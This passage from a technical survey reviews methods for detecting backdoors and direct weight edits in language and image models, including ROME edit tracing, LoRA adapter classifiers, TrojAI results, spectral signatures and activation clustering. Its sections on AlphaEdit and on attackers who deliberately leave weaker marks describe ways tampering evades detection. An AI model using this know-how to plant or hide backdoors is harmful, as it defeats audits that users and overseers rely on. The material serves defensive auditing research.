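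An auditor who has only the suspect model can compare its layers with each other. The auditor computes a statistic for each weight matrix, such as its largest singular value, and looks for a layer that departs from the trend in the layers around it. As with weight differences, this works best when only one layer has changed. It works less well after a MEMIT edit, for example, because the layers next to an edited one have usually been changed too.

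Even a single edited layer is hard to find this way, because clean layers differ from one another. If the weights of a 4,096 by 14,336 MLP writer have a standard deviation of 0.02, the matrix has a norm of about 153, and a rank-one edit of strength 4 raises it by 0.03%, far less than the usual variation between layers. Singular values are more sensitive, but the original weights now act as the noise, which raises the threshold for a visible change from 0.0088 to about 1.75. Unlike random noise, trained weights also have strong directions of their own.

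Checking many statistics also produces false alarms. With ten statistics for each of 224 matrices, the auditor has 2,240 values to check, and a cut-off that clean values exceed only 1% of the time would still wrongly flag about 22 of them per model.

### A statistic that identifies the edited layer in some models

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found a statistic that overcomes these problems in two older models. The statistic is the average cosine between the columns of an MLP writer, where each column is the direction that one hidden unit adds to the residual stream. In a clean matrix these directions are mostly unrelated, so the average is close to zero. Before editing, it was 0.00009 in the layer they edited in GPT-2 XL and 0.00019 in GPT-J.

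A ROME edit adds uvᵀ to the matrix, which shifts column j by v_j times u. Every column therefore moves along the same line, though some may move forwards and others backwards. If the columns all have length ℓ, u has length one and the shifts are small, then

average cosine ≈ (average of v_j)² / ℓ²

If 80% of the columns move forwards by c and 20% move backwards by c, the average shift is 0.6c and the average cosine is 0.36c²/ℓ². If half move each way, the average shift is zero and the statistic doesn't change, however large the edit is.

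Youssef and colleagues found that editing moved more than 80% of the columns the same way in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine rose to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the kind of fact, which is 61 to 196 times the clean value. In GPT-J, it rose by a factor of 8 to 27. The edited matrices also had a much higher average cosine than the clean matrices of every other layer, so an auditor could identify the edited layer without a base model, a trigger or any training. In Llama-3 8B, by contrast, about half of the columns moved each way, and the average cosine stayed at almost exactly zero.

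The activation function may explain the difference. In the GPT models, most inactive hidden units have slightly negative outputs, so the patterns that ROME responds to could mostly share a sign. A hidden unit in Llama-3 multiplies two numbers that can each be negative, so its outputs have mixed signs. Most recent open models use the Llama-3 design, so this test is less useful today than the GPT results suggest.

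These figures are also averages over many edits. For edits to twin cities in GPT-2 XL, the mean was 0.0179 and the standard deviation 0.0165, so some of those edits must have been much less conspicuous than average.

### Why the strongest direction matches the edit in GPT-2 XL

The auditor can also apply the singular value decomposition to the suspect matrix and check whether one of its strongest pieces is the edit. Youssef and colleagues measured the cosine between the edit's output direction u and the output direction of each piece. For the strongest piece, the average cosine was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama-3. The next three pieces in Llama-3 had cosines of 0.37, 0.25 and 0.29.

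Whether an edit stands out in a matrix's singular value decomposition depends on how strong it is compared with what the matrix already contains. Suppose the original matrix has singular values of 10, 6, 5 and so on, and the edit points in unrelated directions. An edit of strength 18 becomes the strongest component of the new matrix, while one of strength 4 ranks somewhere below third, among many ordinary components. If the edit overlaps with some of the original directions, the decomposition splits it among several components.

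*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of ROME edits was 18.5 in GPT-2 XL but 3.9 in Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-weight model from the same family as Llama-3 8B. The size of a rank-one edit equals its singular value. These figures fit the explanation, though the original singular values also differ between the models.

Youssef and colleagues then tried to undo edits by rebuilding the matrix without its strongest pieces. They did this for 310 edits in each model, asking the model for the edited fact again after each one. The first three rows of the table show how often the model still gave the edited answer.

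| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answer, 1 piece removed | 7.4% | 60.7% | 95.5% | 62.9% |
| Edited answer, 4 pieces removed | 1.9% | 6.1% | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| Edited answer, 15 pieces removed | 1.0% | 2.3% | 6.5% | 24.5% |
| Original answer, 15 pieces removed | 93.9% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 62.6% |

In Llama-3, the edit is therefore among the strongest 15 pieces in most cases, but rarely the strongest. Removing those pieces did little other damage, since the models did about as well on six language tasks as they had with the edit in place.

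This suggests another test that needs no base model. Youssef and colleagues gave the models 100 unrelated passages from Wikipedia, removed between 0 and 15 pieces from one matrix, and counted the different continuations each passage received. In GPT-J, passages received an average of 2.46 different continuations with the edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. In Llama-3, where the column statistic fails, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

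An auditor could run this test on the MLP writer of every layer and look for an unusually high count. However, the experiment compared an edited matrix with its original version, which this auditor doesn't have. The test can identify an edited layer only if the counts for clean layers vary by less than the gap between the edited and original counts, which in Llama-3 is only about half a continuation.

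### Recovering the content of an edit

EditScope, the most accurate method in the paper by Youssef and colleagues, recovers the answer that an edit makes the model give, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. They give the model five meaningless placeholder tokens as input and insert an edited matrix. They then train the other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the edit's intended answer. The training uses 600 matrices, each with a different edit, so the model can only get the answer right by extracting it from the matrix.

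On 300 new ROME edits, the trained decoder gave the right answer for 99.4% in GPT-2 XL, 97.6% in GPT-J, 96.5% in Llama-3 and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. For kinds of fact absent from the training set, accuracy was between 87% and 99.7%. The decoder does well on Llama-3 even though that model's strongest direction barely resembles the edit. A trained decoder can combine many weak signals, whereas the cosine test considers one direction at a time.

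EditScope doesn't locate the edit, because the auditor has to specify which matrix contains it. The 600 matrices in its training set are also all edits of the original matrix, so whoever prepares them has the base model and could find the edited layer by subtraction. They could train the decoder and give it to auditors who lack the base model, but publishing a checksum for each matrix would be much less work and would also locate the edit.

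Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They used 3,000 ROME edits to train a single mask that sets a fixed set of weights in the edited matrix to zero, then applied it to 1,700 new edits. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the matrix's weights and made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of the new cases. The figure was 79% for Llama 3.2, also with 10% of the weights removed, and 68% for Qwen2.5 with 15% removed. On kinds of fact absent from training, the mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

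One mask reversed many edits, so the edits can't each depend on a separate set of weights. ROME had made large changes to only 18% of the masked weights, so the mask did not simply select the weights that ROME had changed most. Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the model towards the new answer 35 times as strongly as usual, and attention in later layers amplified this push. In Llama 3.2, the push at the edited layer was modest, and the main increase came much later, in the attention of layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases in both models.

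A detector might be able to look for this shared structure regardless of which fact was edited. So far, it has only led to a way of reversing edits in a layer the auditor already knows about. The mask also needs thousands of example edits in that layer, which again come from the original model.

### Classifiers trained on LoRA adapters

An auditor can collect clean and backdoored models and train a classifier to distinguish them, instead of searching one matrix for a known kind of edit. Much of this work concerns LoRA adapters, small files that contain the update BA but not the model it modifies. An adapter is already a weight difference, so the auditor doesn't need the base weights to compute one. The file also shows which layers the adapter changes, but not whether the change is malicious.

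Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained adapters on the four attention matrices of a single layer, layer 21. For each matrix they computed five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
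- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme

The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate the update in fewer directions than an ordinary task does. A logistic regression classifier uses the resulting 20 numbers to label each adapter clean or poisoned. For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all 100 correctly in every family.

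With 100 test cases, a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. More importantly, the test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters (the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:"), so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a different attack.

These results are directly relevant to tampering confined to one layer, because each adapter changes only one layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also placed the adapters in other layers and used four measures to score how well clean and poisoned adapters separate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27, but only 0.27 for layer 3 and 0.07 for layer 9. So a backdoor confined to an early layer may be much harder to distinguish from a harmless adapter in the same layer. Rank mattered less than layer, with scores between 0.61 and 0.79 across ranks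 at layer 21.

The detector gives one verdict per adapter and does not identify which layers were changed. It also uses only layer 21, so if an adapter changes only layer 9, the detector receives only zero matrices.

*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a larger collection of clean and backdoored adapters, and a classifier that takes the raw updates to every layer's query and value matrices, two of the matrices attention uses to fetch information from earlier tokens. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrices but summarises their updates first. It divides each update among the layer's attention heads and computes 16 statistics per head, including the eight largest singular values. For Llama 2 7B, this gives about 49,000 numbers per adapter, compared with over a billion in the raw updates.

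Pitzalis and colleagues tested whether such classifiers detect a kind of attack that was not in their training data. They trained each one on three kinds of trigger and tested it on a fourth. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Layer 21 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
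| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The layer 21 detector did no better than guessing overall. The version tested was an earlier one that used five statistics instead of 20, so the comparison is a little unfair to the current version, but it shows that a good score on familiar attacks can mean little. PEFTGuard's training was limited to 24 hours, which may have hurt its performance. Its developers reported that it transfers to new attacks without retraining, and these results partly support that claim.

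Z-PEFT can also fail on adapters unlike those in its training set. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out one set of backdoored chat adapters, called Alpaca, the AUROC fell to 0.635. When they left out every adapter made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training, it fell to 0.263, which means the classifier usually rated a clean adapter as more suspicious than a backdoored one. With similar examples in its training set, the classifier separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly in both cases. It had apparently learned features of particular attacks and training methods, in addition to any that backdoors share.

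Z-PEFT covers every layer but doesn't output a location. To look for one, Pitzalis and colleagues examined which statistics contributed most to a verdict. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and no layer consistently dominated. That is unsurprising if the training changed all the layers, and they didn't test adapters confined to a few. PADBench also contains no MLP updates, so the results don't cover the matrices that ROME and MEMIT edit.

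### Classifiers trained on whole models

If the publisher has merged an adapter into the model, the auditor needs the base model to recover the update. Without the base, a classifier has to work on the full weights. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested this approach on many collections of clean and backdoored networks. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

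One team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread, several norms and the singular values, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on language models and 0.95 to 0.99 on networks that play simple games. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.75, on networks that detect objects in images, and was 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 on three sets of malware detectors.

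Another team used individual weights, first selecting the 25 matrices or other weight arrays that best separate clean from backdoored models in the training collection, then the 1,000 most informative weights within those. They ran the method with and without subtracting a reference model, which gives a rough idea of how much a base model helps. For language models that answer questions, the AUROC was 0.97 with the subtraction and 0.90 without it. For two collections of image models, it fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and from 0.99 to 0.97 without the subtraction.

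These classifiers also need models whose weights correspond. If two networks start from different random weights, hidden unit 5 in one has no relation to hidden unit 5 in the other. The team therefore sorted the weights of each matrix by size before comparing them. On small image networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On another collection, which included networks with a common starting point, sorting lowered the AUROC for two of the three architectures from about 1 to about 0.8, because it discards the position of each weight.

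Reese and colleagues confirm that a shared starting point makes detection much easier. When TrojAI fine-tuned all its models from one source, the teams could examine how each model differed from that source. The programme made the task harder by training models from scratch where it could. It couldn't afford to do so for large language models, so all its results for those models come from the easier case.

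The methods use every layer, or the most informative ones, but output only a probability that the model has a backdoor. The selection of 25 arrays describes the training collection, so it does not locate the edit in a suspect model. If every attacker in that collection had edited layer 6, the method would select layer 6 and could miss an edit in a suspect's layer 20. Reese and colleagues warn that harmless outliers, pruning and quantisation can resemble tampering, and that detection gets worse as models grow.

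A third TrojAI team needed no other models. The last matrix of an image classifier has one row for each class, and a backdoor that sends any triggered image to one class tends to leave unusually large positive weights in that class's row. The team summed the weights in each row and applied a standard test for a single outlier. This is like comparing neighbouring layers, but it works better because the rows of one matrix do the same kind of job. The method identifies the attacker's chosen class, but it covers only the final layer and this kind of backdoor.

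### Perturbing the suspect's weights

CLIBE tests a text classifier for tampering by changing its weights and observing how the model responds. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed it for triggers such as a writing style or sentence structure, which have no fixed words to search for. They argue that such a trigger activates a group of hidden units that push the classification towards the attacker's label. Ordinary text leaves these units inactive, but a suitable change to the weights can activate them without the trigger.

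To test a suspect model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, CLIBE optimises a small change to the attention weights until the model labels a few negative reviews positive. It then applies the same change to other negative reviews. In a clean model, the change should work mainly on the reviews used to find it, but in a backdoored model it tends to push the others towards "positive" as well, and by similar amounts. CLIBE measures this similarity by computing the entropy of the changes in score, and flags the model if the entropy is low. It repeats the test for every pair of labels.

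The method needs ordinary text on the right subject, but no base model, triggered inputs or collection of other models. In tests on three attacks, it reached an AUROC above 0.95. Zeng and colleagues also ran it on 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contains a backdoor. They extended the method to text-generating models, using ones modified to produce toxic output.

CLIBE reveals the label that the attacker probably chose, but not which layer the attacker changed. Its optimiser can use any change to the attention weights that activates the backdoor, so the change it finds may be in a layer that nobody tampered with. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that they could edit facts successfully in almost any layer.

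For image models, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, propose a test that uses only the weights and needs no images. It is meant for subtle triggers that cover the whole picture, such as WaNet, which warps the image slightly. A related experiment suggests why the weights might contain enough information. Using the known trigger, they computed the average difference r between the residual streams of triggered and clean images, scaled it to length one, and removed it from every matrix that writes to the stream:

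W_new = W − r rᵀW

Across 33 models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor evidently depends on a single direction. But the experiment removed that direction from all the writers at once, so it doesn't show which of them produced it.

### Changes that leave weaker marks

Most of these methods rely on tampering that concentrates its effect in a few strong directions. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, avoids this by restricting each edit to directions that interfere little with the model's other knowledge, which also makes the edit less prominent in the matrix. Youssef and colleagues found that EditScope recovered the new answer from AlphaEdit edits in only 1.9% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 2.8% in Llama-3.

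Removing the strongest pieces still partly worked, but far more of them had to be removed. Removing 475 of the 1,600 pieces in each edited matrix gave the best result for GPT-2 XL, restoring the original answer in 81% of cases. For Llama-3, the best result was 64%, after 2,162 of 4,096 pieces were removed. When an edit is spread over half the spectrum, the auditor has no single direction to find, even though AlphaEdit changes only five matrices in the whole model.

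AlphaEdit was designed to preserve the model's knowledge, not to avoid detection. An attacker who knows how a detector works could deliberately leave weaker marks. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detectors against such an attacker. Zeng and colleagues tried three attacks designed to defeat CLIBE, and none succeeded.

Weight inspection also has a theoretical limit. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who trains certain simple networks built on random features can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights, if a particular lattice problem is hard to solve. The proof doesn't cover transformers, and it assumes that the auditor has no trusted copy of the model from before the tampering.

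## Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two methods from 2018 for finding poisoned examples in a training set. An auditor runs the training data through the model, records the activations, and looks within each class for a small group of examples whose activations differ from the rest. Both methods were first used on small classifiers, mostly of images. Researchers still use them as baselines. For example, *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) compares its own filter for poisoned code with both. The methods output a list of suspicious examples, so their usefulness for locating an altered layer depends on whether such examples exist and on which layer's activations the auditor records.

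### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) considered a user who trains an image classifier on outside data. An attacker has added images with a trigger and a wrong label, for example planes with one grey pixel and the label "bird". The network learns to classify these images as birds because of the pixel. Since the pixel on its own strongly predicts the label, training tends to amplify its signal in the network's internal representations, which separates the poisoned images from the real birds.

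The method has six steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For one class, record each example's activations at a chosen layer as a vector, and subtract the class average.
3. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its strongest input direction v, the direction along which the examples vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its component along v.
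5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones the auditor expects.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every class, then retrain from scratch on what remains.

Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. Suppose the poisoned examples make up a share ε of the class, their average differs from the clean average by the vector Δ, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If this is large compared with σ², then v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The two groups are separable if

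‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The two groups count as separable if some cut-off along v misplaces less than a fraction ε of each. Their averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart with 5% poison and about 35 with 0.5%.

This condition assumes that the auditor knows the true variances. The finite-sample version replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires on the order of d log n/ε examples, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. For 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is roughly a million examples, up to a constant the proof doesn't specify. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with far less.

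Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results, and at worst it left 57 out of 250. After retraining, the trigger worked at most 0.8 percentage points more often than in a network trained on clean data. Separating the images by the length of their vectors worked less well because the lengths of the poisoned and clean vectors overlapped substantially, and the method failed when applied to the pixels instead of the network's activations.

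### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same situation, in which the auditor trains the network on untrusted data. The auditor records the last hidden layer's activations for every example and groups them by class. Distances become less informative in high-dimensional spaces, so the auditor reduces each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. Two-means clustering then divides each class in two by assigning every example to the nearer of two centres and moving the centres until the clusters settle.

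Two-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the auditor needs another test to tell whether the class is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three, the simplest of which compares cluster sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while classes with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A cluster is therefore suspicious if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.

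The second test uses the silhouette score, which measures whether two clusters describe the data better than one. For an example with an average distance a to its own cluster and b to the other,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the algorithm has split a single cluster in two. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The third test trains a new model without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster's examples. The new model mostly assigns clean examples the label they already have and poisoned examples their original class. Chen and colleagues found this test the most reliable, though it requires another training run.

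When 10% of a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. The method also made no errors on a small film review classifier, where the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

### Results on language and code models

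A model that generates text has no fixed set of classes, so the auditor has to treat all examples as one group or divide them in some other way. A small abnormal subgroup is harder to see in a more varied group.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise computer code. The poisoned examples taught the models to give the same false summary of any function containing the trigger. The researchers tried 28 settings of the defence against nine attacks, which combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

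The usual setting for code models, which scores examples along ten directions instead of one, was not the best for six of the nine attacks. When the trigger was a fixed piece of code in 5% of the examples, the attack success rate after retraining was 98% with the usual setting and 28% with the best one. For a trigger that varied according to a grammar, the rates were 100% and 4%. But when the same trigger was in 10% of the examples, no setting brought the success rate below 99%.

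The defence did worse with more poison. Le and colleagues removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data in their search, so at a 1% poisoning rate the filter could discard about ten clean examples for each poisoned one. At a 10% rate, a filter that catches 90% of the poison still leaves about 1% of the data poisoned, which is enough for a perfect attack. The share of poison a filter catches therefore doesn't reliably show whether it has stopped the attack.

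The number of directions mattered most at the 1% poisoning rate. Settings with ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for three or fewer. A weak pattern probably ranks below several natural ones, so an auditor who keeps only the strongest direction misses it. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion weights, raising the number of directions from 10 to 50 cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 50% and of another from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These settings were also chosen on the assumption that the auditor knew the poisoning rate.

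Other results on code models are mostly worse. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found spectral signatures ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates and cites earlier work that found the same of activation clustering. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on poisoned examples without an explicit trigger, at poisoning rates of 5–20%. The method either missed many of the poisoned examples or discarded large amounts of clean data, and it raised false alarms even on clean datasets. The near-perfect scores of 2018 are therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform on a current language model.

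### Why a direct weight edit leaves nothing to sort

Both methods assume an attacker who can change only the training data. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker "cannot manipulate the training process or final model", and in Tran and colleagues' model, the user does the training. A direct weight edit needs no poisoned examples, so it is outside both threat models.

Suppose someone edits layer 6 of a finished model, and the auditor has the complete, clean training set. Spectral signatures will still select the highest-scoring examples for removal, and two-means will still divide every class in two. The size and silhouette tests should then indicate that the data are clean. This would be correct, but the auditor could easily mistake it for evidence that the model is clean as well. (Retraining from scratch, the last step of spectral signatures, would remove the edit along with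 all the other weights. Few auditors could afford this for a large language model.)

The methods become useful again if triggered inputs appear in the model's live traffic. The auditor can then record activations on a sample of that traffic and look for an abnormal group. However, the share of triggered inputs depends on how often the attacker uses the backdoor, and it could be far below the 5–20% typical of these experiments.

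### How many triggered inputs the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 inputs and records the residual stream after one layer, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. Ordinary inputs vary like random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the backdoor moves each triggered input by a distance δ in one fixed direction. The data then form a matrix of noise plus a rank-one pattern, so the visibility threshold for weight differences applies here too. If p is the share of triggered inputs, the pattern emerges from the noise only if

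p(1 − p)δ² > √(d/n)

The right-hand side is √(4,096/1,000), or about 2.02. An ordinary vector has a length of about 64. With 50 triggered inputs (5%), the backdoor must shift them by more than about 6.5, a tenth of that length. With five (0.5%), the shift must exceed about 20, almost a third of it. The same limit applies to activation clustering if the reduction to ten numbers begins by keeping the strongest principal components, as common ICA software does.

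A shift just above the threshold sorts the inputs poorly. When 5% of inputs are triggered, the average components of the two groups along v are about 2 standard deviations apart at a shift of 7, about 4 at a shift of 8, and between 6 and 7 at a shift of 10. An auditor who already knew the right direction would see a gap of 7 standard deviations at a shift of 7, so most of the difficulty is in finding the direction.

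A larger sample helps if the share of triggered inputs stays the same. With 100,000 inputs, the thresholds fall to about 2.1 for 5% and 6.4 for 0.5%. But adding only clean inputs makes the problem worse. With the same 50 triggered inputs among 100,000, the threshold rises from 6.5 to about 20. The same problem affects large training sets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attack needs about the same number of poisoned examples however large the training set is, so the poison's share shrinks as the set grows.

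An edit to layer 6 does not affect the shift in layers 1 to 5, so no amount of traffic would reveal it there. Triggered inputs may still form a group in those layers because they all contain the trigger's words, but that group would also appear in the base model.

Unlike random noise, real activations have strong directions for topic, language and many other things, which can obscure a backdoor's direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a test of this kind on one of the Llama 2 7B models with a backdoor from poisoned RLHF. They collected activations just before the model's answer for 313 harmful prompts, 313 harmless prompts with similar wording, and harmful prompts with the trigger. Principal component analysis, which finds the same directions as step 3 of spectral signatures, separated the triggered prompts from the others when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were only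 ten.

The noise calculation roughly shows how much harder the second case is. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the threshold would be a shift of about 3.1 with 313 triggered prompts out of 939, and about 12.8 with 10 out of 636. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. On AxBench, principal component analysis's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.695 when half the inputs contained the concept to 0.038 when 1% did.

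### Poisoned training confined to a few layers

A layer-confined change can also come from training on poisoned data with most of the model frozen. The training set then contains poisoned examples, so an auditor who has it can use both methods, but the choice of layer matters more. If training changed only layers 20 and 21, the activations up to layer 19 are the same as the base model's, and training can't have amplified the trigger in them. The auditor therefore has to record activations at the output of layer 20 or a later layer.

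If training changed only the last layer, there are no later hidden activations to record. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested spectral signatures in this situation. They trained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to distinguish two classes, and froze the rest. The target class contained 800 clean and 100 poisoned images. Adding the trigger to images from the other class lowered the model's accuracy on them to 44% on average, compared with 99% for a clean model.

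Spectral signatures flagged 135 images in the target class for each of ten pairs of classes. In eight pairs, none of the flagged images were poisoned. In the other two, the method found 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images. A random selection of 135 would have contained about 15 poisoned images, so the method did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs.

The frozen layers could explain the failure, because training could not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones in any hidden layer. But Saha and colleagues also designed the poisoned images to be hard to find. They looked like the target class, had correct labels and showed no visible trigger. It is impossible to tell how much of the failure was due to the frozen layers without testing ordinary poisoned images in the same frozen network.

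*GradSentry* (2026), a newer filter, uses gradients at the model's output matrix instead of hidden layers. For each training example, it computes the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the matrix, and scores how evenly the gradient's singular values are distributed. Poisoned examples tend to have a more even distribution than clean ones. The difference remained visible under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which suggests that the filter doesn't depend much on which weights the training changes. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show where in the model the change is.

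### Choosing the layer

Both original methods use activations recorded near the output. Tran and colleagues found that many later layers worked and used the second-to-last block of their network because it gave the best results on average. Chen and colleagues got better results on digits with the last hidden layer alone, and argued that early layers represent simple features that mostly add noise.

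*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) shows that the layer just before the classifier can be a poor place to look for triggered images. By that layer, the backdoor has already pushed the triggered image towards the target class, and it may look like any other member of that class. Triggered and genuine images differ most somewhat earlier, where the model has begun to recognise genuine members of the class but the trigger has not yet taken full effect.

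The table gives the share of triggered images that their detector flagged when it used a single layer of a ten-layer image classifier. WaNet is the image-warping trigger, and IAD uses a different trigger for each image.

| Layer | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 2.4% |

An auditor who used only layer 10 would have missed nearly everything. Jebreel and colleagues therefore search for a better layer, using only clean examples. For each class, they average the activations of the clean examples at every layer in the second half of the network and measure how closely each example matches that average. The layer where the match improves most over the previous layer contributes most to recognising the class. Their detector combines this layer with the two before it and flags inputs that match the class average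 much less closely than clean examples do.

Activation clustering also improved with the same choice of layers. On a classifier of traffic signs, it detected 0.3% of triggered images with the usual layer and 96.3% with the selected ones, with about the same rate of false alarms. However, an attacker who controls training can make the activations of triggered inputs resemble clean ones. In a test with the usual layer, this lowered activation clustering's detection rate from 99.5% to 26% and reduced the model's normal accuracy by about one percentage point. Jebreel and colleagues' own detector still caught 94%.

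*DUP* (Hu, Ding et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that classify text. It selects the three layers at which clean examples of different classes are easiest to tell apart, and measures how far each new input is from the clean examples there. It also computes a spectral score for each input from the changes in its activations between consecutive layers. The score is the largest singular value of these changes divided by the sum of all the singular values, so it is high when most of the changes lie along one direction. Adding the spectral score improved the results in ten of twelve comparisons, but usually by about one percentage point or less.

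This detector compares each input with known clean ones, so it can flag a single triggered input regardless of how many others are triggered. It also needs no training data. In principle, it could therefore catch a triggered input at inference time even if the backdoor was added by editing the weights directly, but Hu, Ding and colleagues tested it only on models trained on data that was 20% poisoned.

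### Whether the selected layer is the altered one

Neither of these layer searches can locate tampering, because both use only clean examples and so find the layers that matter most for the model's normal task. A well-made edit to layer 6 barely changes how the model processes clean text, so both searches would select almost the same layers with or without it.

An auditor with triggered inputs could look directly for the layer that separates them best from clean ones. No experiment in these papers tests whether that is the altered layer, because Jebreel and colleagues and Hu, Ding and colleagues did not confine the poisoned training to known layers. It is probably a different layer, because later layers can amplify the shift that an edit produces. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs with 5% triggered, an edit to layer 6 could produce a shift of 4 that grows to 9 after layer 18 and 15 after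 layer 20, then shrinks to 3 by the last layer. With a threshold of 6.5, the triggered inputs would first become visible after layer 18 and stand out most after layer 20. They would not be visible at layer 6, where the edit is, or at the last layer, where an auditor would normally apply activation clustering.

The first layer where the separation is visible is more informative than the layer where it is strongest. If the backdoor causes the separation, the altered layer can't come after the first layer that shows it. In this example, the auditor could rule out layers 19 to 32 as the origin, but 18 candidates would remain.

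The separation may also come from the wording of the triggered inputs. Hu, Ding and colleagues tested their detector using only the first half of the layers of a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Its AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing, when the trigger was a rare word, and 0.98 when the trigger was a biblical writing style. Rewriting a text in that style changes most of its words, so early-layer activations could probably separate triggered inputs from clean ones even in a model without a backdoor. To rule this out, the auditor has to run the same inputs through the base model and compare the two models' activations.

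## Comparing activations layer by layer

An auditor who has the base model can run the same text through both models and subtract one residual stream from the other after every block. Because the input is the same, any difference between the streams must come from the weights.

### The first disagreement

Suppose the suspect model's token embedding matrix and blocks 1 to 11 are exact copies of the base model's. Block 1 then has the same input and weights in both models, so it adds the same vectors to the residual stream. Block 2 therefore gets the same input in both models, and so on up to block 11. The two streams match exactly through block 11 on every input, including those containing the trigger.

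If the residual streams first differ after block 12, that block received the same input in both models but produced different outputs, so its weights must differ from the base model's. The comparison proves this without a trigger or training data.

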